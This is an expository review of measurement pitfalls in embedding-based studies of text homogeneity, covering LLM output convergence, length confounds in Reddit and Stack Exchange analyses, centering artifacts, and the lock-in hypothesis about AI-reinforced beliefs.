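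The experiment also included min-p sampling, a token-selection method designed to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues report that 81% of pairs still had a cosine above 0.7 and 61.2% had one above 0.8. They conclude that a general solution requires changing how models are trained.

### What two different ideas score

The original study's only baseline was a set of random pairs drawn from all the answers, and in nearly all of these pairs the two answers respond to different requests. The pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement and got a median of about 0.11, with almost no pairs above 0.8.

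This is the encoder's random-pair baseline. It is useful because it shows that text-embedding-3-small doesn't have the severe anisotropy of GPT-2 or RoBERTa, but it is the wrong null for convergence. One of the random pairs combines a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two strangers who both wrote the blurb would also produce texts far more similar to each other than that pair.

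A better null is the cosine between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original study's models. They used two methods to identify answers that expressed different ideas. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each request and assigned every answer to one idea, without using embeddings. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the embeddings, and the researchers treated answers in different groups as expressing different ideas.

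| Pairs of answers to the same request | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different ideas, by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by cluster | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs from one model, as originally reported for min-p | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

The cluster method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to define the groups and to calculate the cosines. The labels are better evidence, and the two methods give similar medians. A cosine of 0.7 between two answers to the same request is therefore not evidence that they share an idea.

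A simple model shows how much this changes the scale. Suppose two answers to a request average 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. If a share p of the answers has one common idea and all the others are different, the homogeneity is approximately

0.85p² + 0.70(1 − p²)

The average cosine between pairs of answers is 0.70 when no idea is shared, 0.74 when half the answers share an idea, 0.80 when 80% do and 0.85 when they all do. Going from complete variety to complete agreement therefore raises the average by only 0.15. On a scale that starts at 0.11, a group with no repeated idea would already be two-thirds of the way to 1. The average also doesn't show how similarity varies within a group, so it would be 0.80 as well if everyone expressed the same idea in loosely different words and every pair had a cosine of 0.80.

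Real requests vary too much for one threshold to suit them all. For the 15 labelled requests, the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. A homogeneity of 0.75 would be strong evidence of convergence for a request at the bottom of that range and no evidence for one at the top. Across these requests, the cosine had a median AUROC of 0.727 for identifying which pairs shared an idea, which is better than chance but still leaves many mistakes.

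The stricter null doesn't fully explain why 61.2% of same-model answer pairs score above 0.8. That share is 1.9 times the share for different-idea pairs when clusters are used to identify different ideas, and 3.1 times when labels are used. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this leaves a residual effect, but the comparison is rough because the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so most of them probably involve two models. A model's own habits of phrasing could account for part of the difference.

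The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues call a share of pairs may not be one, because the chart they cite appears to show averages for whole groups of 50 answers, like their chart for ordinary sampling. Counting how many of all same-request pairs from the 43 models score above 0.8 would give a fairer comparison.

Another of the original measures also lacks a null baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 answers most similar to one another among all 1,250 answers from 25 models, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, one model would supply all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, where it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. Fifty answers drawn at random would then leave out any given model 12.5% of the time, so they would come from about 22 models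 on average. The observed average of eight is between these extremes, and nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

### Metaphors about time

The best-known result in the original paper is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. Jiang and colleagues reduced the metaphors' embeddings to two dimensions by keeping the two directions with the most variance. They saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

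A two-dimensional plot can make separate groups look like one. In the 43-model data, the two plotted directions captured only 18% to 19% of the variance. Clustering in more dimensions doesn't settle the number of groups either. In samples of 750 answers from that data, Schaeffer and colleagues found 16 to 18 clusters with one method and one to three with two others.

Schaeffer and colleagues' check on the text itself is more convincing. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and list everything the answer compared time to. They did this for the 2,150 shared answers and for 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An answer can contain more than one metaphor, so the shares in the table can add up to more than 100%.

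| Time compared to | Original models | New models | New models, answers with one metaphor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Thief | 4.5% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% |

The river is by far the most common metaphor, so the answers are highly concentrated but don't form two clusters. A separate instance of the model relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the river was present for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones. No person labelled the answers independently, but recognizing a river is much easier than rating similarity.

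Schaeffer and colleagues describe the rest of the answers as a heavy tail of minority metaphors, which makes the models sound more varied than they are. In the new data, 132 answers listed several metaphors, and all of these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 metaphors found, 26 occurred only in such lists. Among the answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Correcting the description therefore makes this example stronger evidence of concentration.

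The 43 models in the shared set differ from the 25 used for the picture. The set includes only models whose weights anyone can download, so weaving may have been more common among the original 25.

Answers about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics before collecting any data and had the labeller assign each of 100 answers per topic to a single idea. The table shows the results for four topics. The average cosines are calculated from the paper's diversity scores and cover all 750 answers on each topic.

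| Topic | Answers with the most common idea | Average cosine between answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| Time | 68% | 0.70 |
| Hope | 24% | 0.68 |
| Travel | 42% | 0.65 |

The most common idea about time appears nearly three times as often as the most common idea about hope, but the two topics' average cosines differ by only 0.02. Answers about travel are more concentrated on one idea than answers about hope, yet their average cosine is lower. Across all 12 topics, the rankings by idea and by cosine had a correlation of 0.68, so the cosine is of some use. But a small difference between two topics' cosines is very weak evidence of how much their ideas differ.

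### Whether the remedy has to come from training

The failure of min-p sampling is weak evidence that only training can help, because min-p may not increase variety. Schaeffer and others had earlier reanalyzed human ratings collected by the method's inventors and found that min-p produced no more diversity than ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test any change to training.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the prompt asking for metaphors in five ways, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five rewordings raised most measures of how widely the embeddings spread. Under the strongest ones, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

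That drop covers only the answers that the labeller could assign to an idea. The share it couldn't assign rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't measure quality. The result refutes the claim that only retraining can affect the scores, but it doesn't show that a better prompt gives people more good ideas. The problem also persists in the newer models, whose average within-model cosine was 0.805, in line with the original finding.

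Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In their paper, they acknowledge that the division into rivers and weavers may be too simple, and that embeddings may not capture every kind of creative variation.

### A comparison with human answers

The 31,250 human judgments that Jiang and colleagues collected were ratings of the models' answers. The researchers had no answers written by people, so they couldn't tell whether a similarity of 0.8 was unusually high. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose it often.

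*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) adds a human comparison, though for a different set of requests. The study took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and used only prompts with at least three human answers. Twenty-three models with downloadable weights answered each prompt 50 times. The table gives the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt.

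| Measure | One model, sampled twice | Two different models | Two different people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | not tested | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | not tested | 0.666 |
| Overlap of four-character sequences | 0.275 | not tested | 0.133 |

The last measure uses no encoder. It splits each of two answers into overlapping four-character strings and computes the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. One model's answers were more alike than different people's answers on all four measures in each of the 13 languages, so the result does not depend on a single encoder. In Basque, however, the gap in character overlap was only 0.001.

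Comparing one model with several people isn't quite fair, because a person who answered the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many people consult the same model but hear from many different people. That is a good reason to care about the gap of 0.200, but it doesn't show that different models give similar answers.

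For that question, the relevant figures are 0.750 for two models and 0.657 for two people. The gap of 0.093 is much smaller than the distance from 0.750 to the old null of 0.11, but it is consistent. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people were. The other eight all involved one of two very small models whose answers in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense. (Here nonsense lowered the cosine, whereas Phi-4's gibberish in the previous section raised it.)

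In 12 of the 13 languages, answers from different models were more alike than people's answers. The exception was Basque, which is also one of the three languages the models translated into worst. Models' answers tended to be more repetitive, relative to people's, in languages they translated into well. The lower similarity in Basque may therefore reflect the models' poor command of the language more than a wider range of ideas.

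This answers the main objection in the reanalysis, that nobody had compared the models with people. Sharing a prompt makes human answers more similar too, so the shared topic can't explain the gap. The evidence is weaker for different models than for one model sampled repeatedly, because Davey and colleagues used only one encoder to compare different models and didn't check whether text length could explain those results. They did check this for answers from the same model, and cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap.

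Style is harder to rule out. Volunteers may answer in a single line or a long explanation, while chatbots tend to share a polite, organized manner, so two models' answers could have a higher cosine than two people's even if the ideas differed just as much. The character overlap can't settle this because it measures wording. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests were hardly more alike from the same model (0.111) than from different models (0.109), so a model's individual style adds little when the topics differ. But that comparison can't detect a style common to all the models, or one that matters only when the topic is the same. For five of the Qwen models, the embedded text also included the reasoning written before the answer, which could make those models look more alike.

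The human answers don't cover the original study's requests, its commercial models or its metaphors about time. Labelling the ideas in human answers to those requests would show whether people also compare time to a river 80% or 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but they left the results out because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

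## Comment length mistaken for converging opinion on Reddit

Homogeneity scores can also mislead when they track people's writing over time. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology*, Liu (2026) studied about 6 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two Reddit forums where users label their political leaning. Liu reported that conservatives' comments became more alike around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while liberals' comments showed no comparable change. Later that year, in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) traced most of this difference to comment length. Liu has withdrawn the finding in a revision of the original paper.

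The conservatives' average homogeneity was lower after ChatGPT's release than before. It had been falling by about 0.0005 a month, and then it fell more slowly. Liu fitted one straight line to the months before the release and another to the months after, and reported a jump of 0.0081 between them as the effect.

An early warning came when Liu repeated the analysis with 2,377 possible cutoff dates and 1,194 of them gave a larger jump than ChatGPT's release did. Liu originally interpreted this as a gradual build-up, but calls that reasoning backward in the revised version, because a result near the middle of the range gives no reason to single out the release date. The finding had also held up under several other statistical methods, but they all used the same homogeneity scores, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in the scores.

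### Homogeneity and the average embedding

For n embeddings of length 1 whose sum is s,

homogeneity = (‖s‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The squared length of s is twice the sum of the cosines of all pairs, plus n, because each embedding's product with itself is 1. Subtracting n and dividing by n(n − 1) therefore gives the average cosine over pairs. The three word-count texts from the first section, rescaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1.4, 1.4, 1), with squared length 4.92, so the homogeneity is (4.92 − 3)/6 = 0.32, as before.

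The group's average embedding is m = s/n, so the formula can also take the form

homogeneity = (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

With thousands of comments, the homogeneity is almost exactly the squared length of m. For example, if ‖m‖² is 0.924 and n is 3,000, the homogeneity is 0.92397. Anything all the embeddings share makes m longer and raises the homogeneity, even if it has nothing to do with people's opinions.

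### The same comments at different lengths

Liu had used mean-pooled embeddings from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that wasn't trained to compare sentences. To test how length affects its scores, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and embedded the first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words of each, so the commenters and topics were the same at every length. Homogeneity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase about eight times as large as the reported effect.

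Mean pooling helps explain the increase, because it strengthens the shared part of an embedding, as with GPT-2's sentences, and the effect grows with the number of words averaged. If each word's vector had a shared part with squared length 0.485 and an independent remainder, the cosine between averages would be 0.904 for 10 words and 0.993 for 150. The actual cosine rose less, probably because the words in a comment aren't independent.

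Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, had already argued that lengthening documents makes their embeddings more alike, and *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) described the embeddings of longer texts as collapsing into a narrow space. Gao and colleagues attribute the effect more to the variety of content within a text than to its length. Truncating comments can't show which explanation is right, because it removes content along with words. Under either explanation, measured homogeneity can change even if people's opinions don't.

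Liu and Shu repeated the test with two sentence encoders.

| Encoder | Random-pair baseline | Homogeneity between 10 and 150 words | Variance in the leading direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | rises from 0.904 to 0.968 | 32% |
| BGE-base | 0.520 | rises from 0.452 to 0.612 | 3–4% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.111 | stays between 0.125 and 0.151 | 3–4% |

BGE's score rose by 0.160 and DeBERTa's by 0.064, so training an encoder to compare sentences doesn't necessarily make it insensitive to length. Relative to the possible increase, though, DeBERTa's rise was larger. It covered 67% of the distance between its score at 10 words and the maximum of 1, compared with 29% for BGE.

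Liu and Shu also emphasize that a single direction accounts for 99.9% of DeBERTa's homogeneity. That figure is weaker evidence against DeBERTa than it seems, because the same calculation gives 94.4% for all-mpnet-base, the least length-sensitive of the three models. Homogeneity is nearly the squared length of the average embedding, so the direction closest to that average will usually account for most of the homogeneity.

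### How shrinking comments produced a break

Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Homogeneity scores computed with DeBERTa are lower for shorter comments, so the conservatives' score fell and then levelled off.

Suppose homogeneity falls from 0.940 to 0.928 over two years, then stays at 0.928. A straight line fitted to the first 47 months includes both the fall and the flat stretch, so it still slopes downward at the end and reaches about 0.925. The actual score is 0.003 higher, and the analysis shows this gap as a jump in month 47, even though the score didn't change that month.

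Liu and Shu built a length placebo to find out how much of the reported effect came from length. For each group and month, they replaced every comment in their sample with a random comment of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This keeps the distribution of lengths but discards the original topics, authors and dates. They repeated the replacement 50 times, reusing the existing embeddings.

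Liu and Shu then compared the jump for conservatives in r/AskConservatives with the jump for liberals in r/AskALiberal. In their sample of 915,225 comments, the conservatives' jump was larger by 0.0089. With the placebo, it was larger by 0.0072 on average, or 81% of the original difference. The conservatives' monthly placebo scores also correlated with their real scores at 0.97. Both differences are uncertain, so the 81% is approximate, but the difference that remained after Liu and Shu adjusted for the placebo was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

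One weakness of the placebo is that short comments may say different things from long ones. If a forum's users replaced long arguments with one-line agreement, the placebo would reproduce part of that real change, which would then be mistaken for an effect of length.

Liu and Shu ran a simulation using 8,000 comments of at least 200 words, cut to match the lengths that each group had written in each month. Every simulated group drew on the same comments, so only length could produce a difference. With DeBERTa the simulated difference was 0.0069, or 78% of the observed one. With BGE it was 0.0144, compared with an observed 0.0151. With all-mpnet-base both differences were small, at 0.0032 simulated and 0.0031 observed.

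One test uses only the opening words of long comments, which may not resemble comments that were short to begin with. The placebo avoids this problem by using naturally short comments. Because the two tests agree closely, they are good evidence that length caused most of the reported effect.

In another simulation, one group's comments became 30% shorter over the first two years, while the other group's stayed the same length. Nothing changed in December 2022, but the analysis found a significant difference at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa, 70% with BGE and 10% with all-mpnet-base.

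### What remained after correcting for length

Liu and Shu's corrected measure sorts comments into five groups by length, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. It calculates homogeneity within each group and averages the five results, so a shift from long comments to short ones no longer changes the score by itself.

With DeBERTa, the correction reduced the difference between conservatives and liberals from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations of the monthly scores, and the difference was no longer significant. With all-mpnet-base on all 6 million comments, the difference was 0.00. This isn't strong evidence that the two groups changed equally, because Liu calculates that the corrected comparison could reliably detect only very large differences. The test for conservatives alone is more informative because it could reliably detect a jump about half as large as the one in the original paper.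 It found no significant jump when the data started in 2019.

However, the result depends on the starting date. When Liu used data starting in 2021, the conservatives' corrected jump was significant, but left-leaning users of r/AskConservatives had a larger one, and only theirs remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Liu and Shu also chose their corrected measure after seeing the problem with the original, so these results need confirmation on data that did not influence that choice.

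Two supporting results in the original paper also failed. One used 62,240 monthly records of individual authors to link the amount of AI-like text in a forum to later changes in similarity. But each author's record contained the score for the whole group, so the analysis had only 84 months of data. The other found that conservatives' comments varied less in word diversity after 2022, but the spread in word diversity had a correlation of 0.98 with the spread in comment length.

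In the corrected data, Liu and Shu did find one large change, in the squared distance between the average embeddings of left-leaning and right-leaning users within each forum. Between 2019 and 2022, this distance fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018 in r/AskConservatives and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. Comment length can't explain the fall, because a length placebo never produced a distance above 0.001. Most of the fall happened by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

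The distance may have fallen because the two camps started discussing the same subjects, not because they came to agree. Encoders often give similar embeddings to opposite claims about a subject. Prolific authors may also account for part of the early gap. When Liu and Shu pooled each year's comments and left out pairs by the same author, the 2019 distance in r/AskConservatives was only 0.0045. They did not test why the distance fell.

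### Growing answers on Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, answers became longer instead of shorter. Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers posted on eight of its sites between January 2018 and March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, homogeneity measured with DeBERTa jumped by 1.62 standard deviations on Super User, a site about computers, and by 1.63 on Unix & Linux. A researcher could easily have reported these increases as a sign that people were copying ChatGPT.

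But the average answer had grown from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The length placebo rose more than the real scores did, by 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations. After accounting for length, Liu and Shu did not find with any encoder that the four technical sites had become more homogeneous than the four on subjects such as history and philosophy.

Results from two platforms don't show how large this bias is elsewhere, and its direction depends on the encoder. For the Stack Exchange answers, homogeneity rose with length when measured with DeBERTa, hardly changed with BGE, and fell with all-mpnet-base up to about 40 words.

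### When centering reverses a real effect

Centering is a common remedy for anisotropy, but it can introduce a different error. Liu and Shu demonstrated this using an experiment in which AI assistance did make people's writing more alike. In that experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and had each person write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, another could request up to five ideas, and the third wrote without AI.

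Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than the unassisted ones, but the assisted stories were more like each other. Doshi and Hauser calculated each story's cosine with the average embedding of the other stories in its group and multiplied it by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points and access to five by 0.72, compared with a range of 8.1 points among the unassisted stories. The assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers. A later extension, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), used ten AI personas to generate 300 varied plots and suggests that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same kind of help.

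Liu and Shu embedded the stories again with their three encoders. For writers with one AI idea, the homogenizing effect appeared under all three, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations of the unassisted stories' scores. They then subtracted the average embedding of all the stories from each story's embedding and recalculated the cosines, which rescales every centered embedding to length 1. The effect reversed under every encoder, and the assisted stories looked more varied than the unassisted ones.

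A small example with two stories per group shows how this can happen. The average of all six embeddings is (10, 0, 0).

| Group | Embeddings | Cosine | After centering | Cosine after centering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI idea | (10, −1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) | 0.98 | (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) | 0 |
| Five AI ideas | (10, −1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) | 0.98 | (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) | 0 |
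| No AI | (10, 2, 1.5) and (10, 2, −1.5) | 0.96 | (0, 2, 1.5) and (0, 2, −1.5) | 0.28 |

The two stories in each AI group are 2 apart, and the two unassisted stories are 3 apart. Centering alone doesn't change these distances. But the AI stories are close to the overall average, so their centered embeddings are only 1.41 long, compared with 2.5 for the unassisted stories. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 shrinks the distance within each AI group to 1.41 and the distance between the unassisted stories to 1.2, so the unassisted stories end up closer together than the stories in each AI group.

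The real data had the same structure. About two-thirds of the stories came from the AI groups, which pulled the overall average towards them, and their centered embeddings were shorter.

One can avoid the problem by measuring each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, without rescaling. This measure gives the same result with or without centering, and it recovered the original effect, with a size of 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

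Liu and Shu conclude that a strong experimental design can protect against a weak encoder. Random assignment makes the groups of writers comparable, but their stories can still differ in length because AI help can itself make people write more. The assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. After adjustment for length, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations and no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

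### Shared news

Homogeneity can also rise because many people are discussing the same event. Liu and Shu chose 30 US political events in advance and measured the similarity of comments from different Reddit threads in the weeks around each one. Similarity rose in the week of the event and the week after, by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly deviation, and returned to normal by the sixth week.

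For each week, they also found the direction in which the embeddings varied most and took it to represent the main topic. After they removed that direction, similarity no longer rose around the events. Similarity within threads, where people were already discussing one subject, didn't rise either. This suggests that people were discussing the same topic, but not in a more similar way. However, a single direction is only a rough stand-in for a topic, and the test uses centered embeddings despite the risk seen with the stories. Liu and Shu present the test as a demonstration of the problem and don't claim to have solved it.

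The largest rise in r/AskALiberal came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Any comparison of comments before and after ChatGPT's release includes that week in the "after" period, so a researcher could mistake the attack's effect for an effect of AI.

### Other studies and a proposed protocol

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogeneity or diversity and rated each one's risk of these errors. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that track changes over time as having at least a medium risk, but only 4 of the other 19. None of the 12 appeared to adjust its similarity scores for length. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgments, four of them based on incomplete information, and a high risk doesn't mean that a study's result is wrong.

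Only one of the 12 centers its embeddings. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to coding contests between 2019 and 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' literal code grew more alike, as measured by counts of short token sequences. Their similarity as measured with an encoder trained on code did not change significantly. Burtch concludes that AI standardizes how people write code but not how they solve problems.

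The distinction is useful, but the evidence that approaches converged less than the code did is weak. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between programs fell by 0.0017 a month when Burtch used token counts and by 0.0007 a month when he used the encoder. The 95% interval for the encoder's figure runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. That range includes the token-count figure, so approaches may have converged as fast as the code did.

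To avoid such errors, Liu and Shu propose that researchers report the random-pair baseline and the variance in the leading directions before any trend. They recommend using a sentence encoder, comparing texts of similar length, and avoiding centered cosines when one group's texts are closer to the overall average than another's. The length placebo should appear next to the main result. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also warns that diversity scores aren't comparable when text lengths differ. It tests cutting every text to the length of the shortest. This works as a crude control, but adding a source with shorter texts means recalculating all the scores.

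Liu and Shu also recommend separating the effect of news, trying several encoders and starting dates, and running the whole analysis on simulated data with no effect. In their simulations with no change in length, the Reddit analysis found a significant difference in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%. A p-value near 0.02 from this design would therefore be weak evidence even if the homogeneity scores were sound.

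## The lock-in hypothesis and the measurement of entrenched belief

Even if the Reddit comments had become more alike, this wouldn't show that people's beliefs had hardened. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots could harden beliefs through a feedback loop. A model learns people's beliefs from its training data and repeats them in its answers, which reinforces those beliefs. People then express them again in their own writing, and developers train the next model on it.

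Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs dominates and persists, while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. Their examples of beliefs a population could converge on are geocentrism, which is false, and slavery, which is harmful. Entrenchment is the persistence part of this definition. An entrenched belief doesn't respond to new evidence, whether a single model holds it or a whole population does.

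### When double counting takes over

In the mathematical version of the hypothesis, one model and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. In each round, the users take new noisy measurements. Each user combines their own measurements with the model's latest estimate, and the model combines all the users' estimates.

The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose a user bases an estimate on ten measurements and tells the model, which includes them in its own estimate. The user then treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, so the same ten measurements count again, and the mistake repeats in the next round.

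How much this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The group converges on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the product is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the true value. Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because each member tends to get less weight as a group grows.

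The theorem doesn't establish how far the final belief will be from the truth. Above the threshold, the earliest measurements get counted most often, so later ones have less and less influence. The paper's equations imply that with 100 users and a product of 1.1, each round's measurements count about 5% less than those of the round before. The final estimate is then about as accurate as an average of a few thousand measurements, with a typical error about 2% of that of a single measurement. The group would be extremely overconfident in a belief that was nearly correct. The error would be larger with far fewer users, or if the early measurements were all off in the same direction, which the model rules out by assuming independent measurements.

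### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views. The same model played an authority, which read the group's opinions and announced its own view. The agents then updated their opinions, and the cycle repeated for up to 200 rounds.

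Another model, GPT-4.1, placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite extremes. This measured stance directly, whereas a cosine could have given opposite opinions nearly the same score. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

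The agents' agreement convincingly demonstrates the loop, but their extreme positions may come partly from the instructions. The prompt required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and prohibited calling the issue complex, which discourages positions near the middle. The agents also received no new facts about the topic after they had converged, so the simulation doesn't test whether their final beliefs would resist evidence. Qiu and colleagues list that test as future work.

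### Lineage diversity

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They analyzed the users' messages, whereas the Hivemind study measured the homogeneity of model outputs.

A language model listed the concepts in each conversation as short phrases, such as "climate change" or "economic resilience". The encoder voyage-3-large turned each phrase into a vector of 256 numbers, and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree. Specific concepts are the leaves, related concepts share a small branch, and the whole tree is the largest branch. The main analysis used only the concepts the paper calls value-laden, which are the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

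To calculate what they call lineage diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from the messages and found the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B is the number in that branch, then

lineage diversity = [log T − log(average of T/B)] / log T

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair meets in a branch of 100. T/B is then 100 for every pair, and the diversity is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, using logarithms to base 10. The diversity would be 1 if all pairs met only at the top of the tree, and 0 if the two concepts in every pair were identical.

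The average in the formula gives close pairs a very large weight. If 1% of the pairs are identical (T/B = 10,000) and the other 99% meet only at the top (T/B = 1), the average is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 101. The diversity is again about 0.5, although nearly all the pairs are unrelated. A population can therefore score 0.5 if it talks about one broad area, or if it has very varied interests and a few popular phrases.

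The effect is stronger in a larger tree. With 5.4 million concepts, the diversity falls from 1 to 0.5 if just one pair in about 2,300 is identical. A phrase that made up 2% of all mentions would produce about that many identical pairs, so one big news story could change the score considerably.

Using short phrases keeps the length of a conversation from distorting the embeddings the way it did on Reddit. But the phrases usually contain no stance. Someone who calls climate change a hoax and someone who calls it an emergency could both contribute the phrase "climate change", so opposed views on one topic may end up in the same branch, or even at the same leaf. This is an inference from the instructions for extracting concepts and the examples in them, and Qiu and colleagues don't test it. If it's right, a fall in lineage diversity shows that people are discussing a narrower range of subjects,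 but they may still disagree as much as ever.

### Mixed results from WildChat

The hypothesis predicts that diversity will fall over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

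They also predicted that diversity would turn downward whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, since the new version may have learned from more recent human writing. They looked for a sudden change in the trend at each switch because most other influences change gradually. Value-laden diversity turned downward at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch is less certain, because some other measures of diversity showed no clear fall and one pointed upward.

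A sudden change still doesn't identify the cause. A new version may be better at certain tasks or refuse different requests, and either could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. One could check this by repeating the analysis at many dates when nothing changed, as Liu did with the Reddit data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur and describe the results as early-stage evidence.

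The last test followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. In the main variant, which covered value-laden concepts from 181 users, diversity was lower after version changes, but the result wasn't significant (p = 0.07). All six variants of the test found lower diversity, and two of the results were significant. Because the variants use overlapping data, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tests would be.

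### Similar text and fixed beliefs

Even if the fall in diversity were certain, it would not show that anyone's beliefs had become entrenched, because text can be similar or varied whether or not the beliefs it expresses respond to evidence.

| | Belief responds to evidence | Belief doesn't respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar text | Doctors give the same new advice after a large trial | Members of a group repeat one slogan and ignore contrary results |
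| Varied text | Investors with different information revise different forecasts | Someone finds a new argument every week for the same conclusion |

In the top left cell, people's texts become more alike because the people have seen the same evidence. A monitor that treated homogeneity as a warning sign would flag a population that was learning. Flagging the slogan would be correct, but the score alone couldn't distinguish it from the doctors' advice.

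The bottom right cell is a missed case because the text keeps changing while the belief stays the same. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes a similar case in simulated characters, which can produce varied daily prose while stuck in the same stage of life or pattern of relationships.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists the two properties as separate risks. It uses "interpretive lock-in" for an early reading of an ambiguous concept that becomes the default in later use, and "monoculture" for different models settling on the same reading. Each can worsen the other, but a measure of uniformity at one moment can't show that a reading persists.

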